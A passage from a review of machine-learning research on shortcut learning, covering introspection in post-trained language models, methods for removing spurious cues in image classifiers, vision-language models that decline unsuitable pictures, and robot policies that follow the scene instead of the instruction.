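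*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares Gemma3-27B before and after post-training. The base version reported an injected thought in about 40% of the trials that had one and 42.3% of those that didn't, so it couldn't tell them apart. The post-trained version detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms.

The researchers then tested several kinds of training on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Some versions used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

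| Version of the model | Difference |
|---|---|
| Published version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Published version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned version, then DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| Fine-tuned version, then more fine-tuning on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuned version, then DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Base model, then DPO without fine-tuning | +8.4 |

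DPO produced the ability, but supervised fine-tuning did not, even when it used the better answers from the same kind of data. The contrast between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter. Researchers have rarely changed the training method and measured the effect on self-report, as they did here.

It is less clear whether DPO created the ability or brought it out. The researchers trace detection to two groups of features. One responds to unusual changes in the model's activity, and the other produces the default answer "no" unless the first group suppresses it. They didn't find this mechanism in base models, which suggests that DPO created it. But 5,000 training pairs were enough to produce the ability, and pairs from any one subject area had some effect, so the model probably didn't learn it from examples of introspection. DPO may have taught the model to answer "no" by default,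 which let an existing signal affect the answer.

There is stronger evidence that post-trained models have more of this ability than they normally show. Removing the direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Lindsey found that some older Claude models also did better in versions trained to avoid refusals.

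A change of prompt can have a comparable effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected ideas into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied that anything had happened, although its inner layers contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its default answers alone would have suggested that it lacked the skill. Searching for similar hidden signals in a base model before and after DPO would help show which part of the ability post-training adds.

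## What happens when the shortcut is removed

If a shortcut is keeping a model from learning a skill, the model should learn the skill once the shortcut is gone. Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by changing the training task, the weight of individual examples, or the data. This works if the model gets better at cases where the shortcut used to mislead it. But the model may instead switch to a different shortcut, or it may only lose the part of its score that came from the old one, as probably happened with Xu's penalty on answers that stay the same when video frames are shuffled.

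*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) compared training with and without a shortcut. ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, scored 99.6% on ordinary handwritten digits after training on ordinary digits, but only 38.4% after training on digits whose colour revealed the answer. With photographs from 200 classes, giving each class its own visual style in training lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 41.4% to 0.5%, which is chance.

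We can't tell from these scores whether the networks failed to learn the real skill or learned it and didn't use it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, looked into this by training a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs. The pictures had four added cues, such as a coloured border, and each cue matched the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on new pictures of the same kind, but 0% on the worst combination of misleading cues. When Alavi randomized all four cues during training, the worst-case score rose to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% the network could reach from the animals alone.

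Alavi then froze the network that had trained with the cues and retrained only its last layer on pictures with randomized cues. This raised the worst-case score to only 19.0%. In a similar experiment with birds, where the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer gave 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The pretrained network evidently had the skill already, while the one trained from scratch probably lacked it. The second conclusion is less certain. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so a score of 19.0% means the retrained layer was still relying on the cues, which may have masked some ability to recognize the animals.

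### Changing the task

In *contrastive learning*, an encoder learns without labels by telling pairs of similar images from pairs of dissimilar ones. It can ignore some useful features, such as shape, if others, such as colour, are enough to separate the pairs. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains mathematically why an encoder can do well on InfoNCE, a common loss for this task, and still discard features.

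The team, from MIT and the University of Pittsburgh, made the pairs harder to tell apart. The MIT News article *Avoiding shortcut solutions in artificial intelligence* reports that the encoder got better at some features but worse at others, and seemed almost to lose the simpler ones. This makes sense if harder pairs only change which feature is useful. When the dissimilar images also share a colour, training encourages the encoder to learn shape but no longer to keep colour.

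Their solution, *implicit feature modification*, trains the encoder on the original task and, at the same time, on a version that removes the information the encoder is currently using to separate the pairs. To solve the second version, the encoder has to find other features. With this training, the encoder improved on texture, shape and colour together, and on every feature the team measured in medical images of lung disease. The encoder therefore had the capacity to represent all these features, but the original task had put too little pressure on it to learn them.

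Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge*, apply a similar idea to labelled pictures:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and freeze it.
2. Train a second network to alter each picture as little as possible, but enough that the frozen classifier finds every class equally likely.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered pictures with their original labels, alternating with step 2.

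If the first classifier relied on colour, the altered pictures no longer contain that clue. With coloured digits, the second network learned to change the colours and leave the shapes alone. With photographs, it mostly added noise or blur. The table gives accuracy in percent on tests where the shortcut doesn't help or points to the wrong answer.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Roadblocks |
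|---|---|---|
| Digits, with colour misleading in 0.5% of training pictures | 35.2 | 66.6 |
| Digits, with colour misleading in 5% of training pictures | 82.2 | 88.7 |
| Heavy makeup, with gender as the shortcut | 33.8 | 64.1 |
| Actions, with the background as the shortcut | 49.9 | 69.5 |

The new classifiers were better at the intended tasks, and the gain was largest where the shortcut had rarely failed in training. On the makeup task, the reported averages imply that accuracy also rose from about 90% to 95% on faces where gender predicted the right answer, so the improvement on other faces didn't come at the expense of these. But Niu and colleagues took the scores for ordinary training from earlier papers, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap.

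A roadblock only stops the new classifier from using what the old one used, so the new one could still settle on a second shortcut. The method has no way to distinguish a second shortcut from the intended skill. Niu and colleagues suggest blocking what each new classifier uses until the next one can no longer fit the training data, though they usually stopped at two. They also recommend combining the classifiers, since a simple feature can be useful.

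### Giving easy examples less weight

Spectral decoupling changes the loss so that no example benefits from a very large margin. Dagaev and colleagues change how much each example counts. They first train a very small network, which should be able to learn little besides shortcuts. Each example then gets the weight

w = 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the small network gives to the right answer. The large network trains on the weighted examples.

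Suppose 30% of the pictures contain a shortcut, and the small network gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 on those and 0.5 on the rest. Each shortcut picture then gets a weight of 0.02 and each of the others 0.5, so the shortcut pictures make up only 1.7% of the total weight. From the first step onwards, training therefore does little to push the large network towards learning the shortcut.

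Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, adding a marker (a short red or blue line, or faint noise) to 30% of the pictures. After ordinary training, the networks did badly when the marker belonged to the wrong class. After weighted training, they did almost equally well with a helpful marker, a misleading one or none, though their accuracy on pictures without a marker dropped slightly.

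The small downside means ordinary training had already taught the networks to recognize the objects, at least when no marker was present. So the method changed what the networks relied on more than what they could do. This isn't surprising, because 70% of the training pictures had no marker, and the networks could only classify those by looking at the object. If every picture had included a marker, the method would have had few useful examples to emphasize.

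The size of the first network matters. When the researchers used the weights to guess which pictures had a marker, they were right about 91% of the time with weights from the small network, but only 70% with weights from a large one, which is no better than calling every picture unmarked. The large network had learned the ordinary pictures too, and weighting by its confidence made the final network worse at them.

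These remedies may help little when a shortcut often fails. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several remedies on artificially altered digits. The remedies gave no substantial gain when 85% or fewer of the training examples with the shortcut feature had the matching label. At 95%, most of them made the model better at ranking positive cases above negative ones, by about 5 to 10 percentage points. This fits the earlier calculation that an easy feature leaves plenty of learning signal unless it is nearly always right. On chest X-rays, the benefits varied more.

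### Teaching a model to decline

The proof by Ahmed and colleagues that a model can ignore the picture and still have a low loss suggests an obvious remedy, which is to add a loss that requires the model to use the picture. They define the advantage of a picture v as

A(v) = ln p(answer | question, v) − ln p(answer | question, blank picture)

and train the model to give the right picture a higher advantage than several wrong ones:

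loss = −ln (e^A(right picture) / Σ e^A(v)),

where the sum covers all the pictures. A model that ignores pictures gives them all the same advantage, so with five pictures its loss is stuck at ln 5, or 1.61. Ahmed and colleagues prove that such a model can never minimize the ordinary loss and this one together, provided the picture carries some information about the answer.

A model trained on this loss still invented answers about unsuitable pictures almost as often as before. The blank-picture term is the same for every picture, so it cancels out, and the loss doesn't affect what the model does with a blank picture. A model can therefore be good at picking the right picture and still invent an answer when it has none.

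Their actual method, TIDE, uses a different contrast, which the proof doesn't cover. It has two stages:

1. Train only the projector, so that the representation of the right picture is closer to that of the question than the representations of four wrong pictures are.
2. Freeze the projector and train small added weights in the language model. The model should answer when it sees the right picture and decline when it sees any of the three unsuitable kinds described earlier.

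In 15 runs with ten models, the share of unsuitable pictures for which the models invented an answer fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The second stage seems to be responsible, because the first stage alone raised the share from 45.0% to 72.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows what happened when the researchers trained the same model with only the second stage and varied the examples. Its figures are percentages from a smaller test.

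| Training examples | Invented answers, unsuitable picture | Refusals, right picture | Accuracy, right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Right pictures only | 96.4 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Right pictures, plus questions the picture can't answer | 77.3 | 0.4 | 56.8 |
| All four kinds of picture | 6.1 | 22.2 | 51.8 |

Fine-tuning only on the right pictures raised accuracy by seven points but more than doubled the rate of invented answers. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions didn't solve the problem, so the model had to be trained on unsuitable pictures too.

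TIDE taught the models when to decline, but there is little evidence that it taught them to interpret images better. Accuracy hardly changed on MMStar, and it went from 56.2% to 56.7% on HallusionBench, which tests whether models depend on the picture. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions that came with the right picture, and the runs with the fewest invented answers had the most refusals. In one run, InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of such questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

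TIDE only partly tests the effect of removing the shortcut because it leaves the clues in the questions. When the picture is suitable, the model can still earn credit by guessing from the text.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. If each task in the training data has its own background or camera angle, the model can identify the task from the image and ignore the instruction. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several such models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from a different angle. They then swapped the angles, so that each instruction came with the view used for the other task in training.

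Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the model's visual features. Training improves the classifier as usual, but changes the visual features in the opposite direction, to increase the classifier's error. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Training | Success, swapped views | Followed the view instead | Success, usual views |
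|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Ordinary | 0 | 99 | 70 |
| π0 | Scrubbed | 48 | 0 | 69 |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 0 | 100 | 66 |
| π0.5 | Scrubbed | 28 | 28 | 45 |
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 10 | 0 | 62 |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 73 | 0 | 74 |

With the shortcut removed, π0 learned to follow instructions from the same recordings with almost no loss in performance, so the recordings alone don't explain the original failure. The models started from pretrained language models, however, so scrubbing may have preserved an ability to follow instructions more than it created one. With π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three runs. In the third, the model followed the view about 90% of the time. Average success with the usual views also fell. SmolVLA never followed the view, even after ordinary training, yet it succeeded only 10% of the time when the views changed, so a low score after a distribution shift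 is not enough to diagnose a shortcut.

The method also worked on a real robot that had to move a cup to the left or right. In training, the left-hand task always had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, while the right-hand task had a green cup and no towel. When these cues conflicted with the instruction, a variant of SmolVLA followed the cues every time. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction every time, although this result comes from a single training run.

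Scrubbing didn't erase the cue, since simple probes could still tell the task from the visual features after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing during training in ways that evaded the classifier, which made the instruction a more consistent signal. Penalizing attention to the image was less effective. By their measure, it made the instruction by far the larger influence on π0's internal activity, but π0 still followed the view 68% of the time.

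Their results may be somewhat optimistic, because they chose the scrubbing strength partly by how well it worked on swapped views. Their method also requires a label for the task each recording shows, whereas VETO needs no labels for the shortcut. So far they have tested their method only on pairs of tasks.

Telling a model which parts of the image matter may work better than a general penalty. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained models to attend to the robot and the objects involved in the task. On a simulated stacking task, π0.5's success rate rose from 61% to 88% with distracting objects on the table, and from 94% to 96% without them.

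PerturBot changes the training data instead. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 to put a named object into a named container, and made three changes to the recordings:

- They inserted distracting objects into the view of the camera on the robot's wrist, away from the gripper's path, so that the recorded movement was still correct.
- They added detailed descriptions of the object, its position and the movement.
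- They added segments of random and failed movements, labelled with what the robot was actually doing.

The table gives success in 50 trials on a real robot, and two kinds of error in separate tests, all in percent.

| Training | Success | Reached for a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| Twice as many ordinary recordings | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| Inserted distractors only | 52 | 36 | 80 |
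| Wrist camera removed | 26 | 12 | 88 |
| All three changes | 84 | 20 | 24 |

Removing the wrist camera took away a shortcut and led to the fewest errors with distractors, but it didn't improve the robot's skill. The errors fell only because the robot had lost information it needed. It chose the right object in 48% of tests, compared with 88% after ordinary training and 90% with all three changes.

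To catch such cases, Liu and colleagues score a robot on two things at once: R, how much its movement changes when it shouldn't, and S, how much of a required change it makes. They combine these as

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A robot that ignores an input has an R of zero, but its S is also zero, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score predicted errors in the shortcut tests much better than ordinary success did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.31.

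Inserting distractors is the cleanest test of removal in this study, because it leaves the movements to be learned unchanged. It nearly halved the errors with distractors, but with only 50 trials, the ten-point rise in success could be due to chance. The improvement after empty grasps doesn't show that the shortcut had been blocking the skill, because the new recordings also included examples missing from the ordinary ones.

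### When another shortcut takes over

Real images usually contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset, in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. They found that methods that reduced reliance on one cue increased reliance on others, and they saw the same pattern on ImageNet. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* also proposes Last Layer Ensemble, a method meant to address several shortcuts at once.

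Alavi repeated the test with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples that a first network got wrong. It closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the gap caused by misleading objects to 16.4 points. Even so, the score on the worst combination of cues rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. Randomizing both cues raised it to 94.1%.

Alavi also offers a theory of why this happens. In a simple linear model, each cue adds to the score of the right answer when it is helpful and subtracts from it when it is misleading. The size of its contribution is

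s = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is how often the cue matches the label in training. The intended feature contributes in the same way, and the model is right when the total is above zero.

Suppose a model classifies pictures of birds using three cues: the bird itself (correct 85% of the time), the background (95%) and a watermark (90%). The cues contribute 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20 respectively. The table gives the total for a picture in which the bird indicates the right answer.

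| Cues randomized in training | Only the watermark misleads | Both cues mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | −3.41 |
| Background | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Both | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Randomizing the background makes the model fail when the watermark is misleading, although it was right in those cases before. The watermark's contribution is 2.20 throughout, so the model has not come to rely on it more. The model fails because the background previously outweighed the watermark and no longer does. Showing that a model relies more on a second shortcut requires changing that cue alone and measuring how much the model's output moves, both before and after removing the first shortcut.

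Real networks behaved much as the theory predicts. In bird photographs with both background and watermark cues, randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst combination of cues rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when Alavi randomized both cues. The losses can be much larger when many cues remain. In cat and dog pictures with eight cues, randomizing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

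Showing that a model avoids a known shortcut is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the intended skill. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, criticizes the usual tests of remedies on the same grounds.

An attempt to remove a shortcut may also leave it in place. Alavi could randomize cues exactly in pictures that came with separate backgrounds and objects. When an image generator made the changes, the worst-case score on UrbanCars reached only 72.0%. Across three datasets, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had really changed the background to the other type. Edits that damage the intended feature can also lower scores. In the bird pictures with randomized backgrounds, swapping in the wrong kind of bird in 5% of the edits without changing the label lowered the worst-case score from 93.4% to 63.4%.
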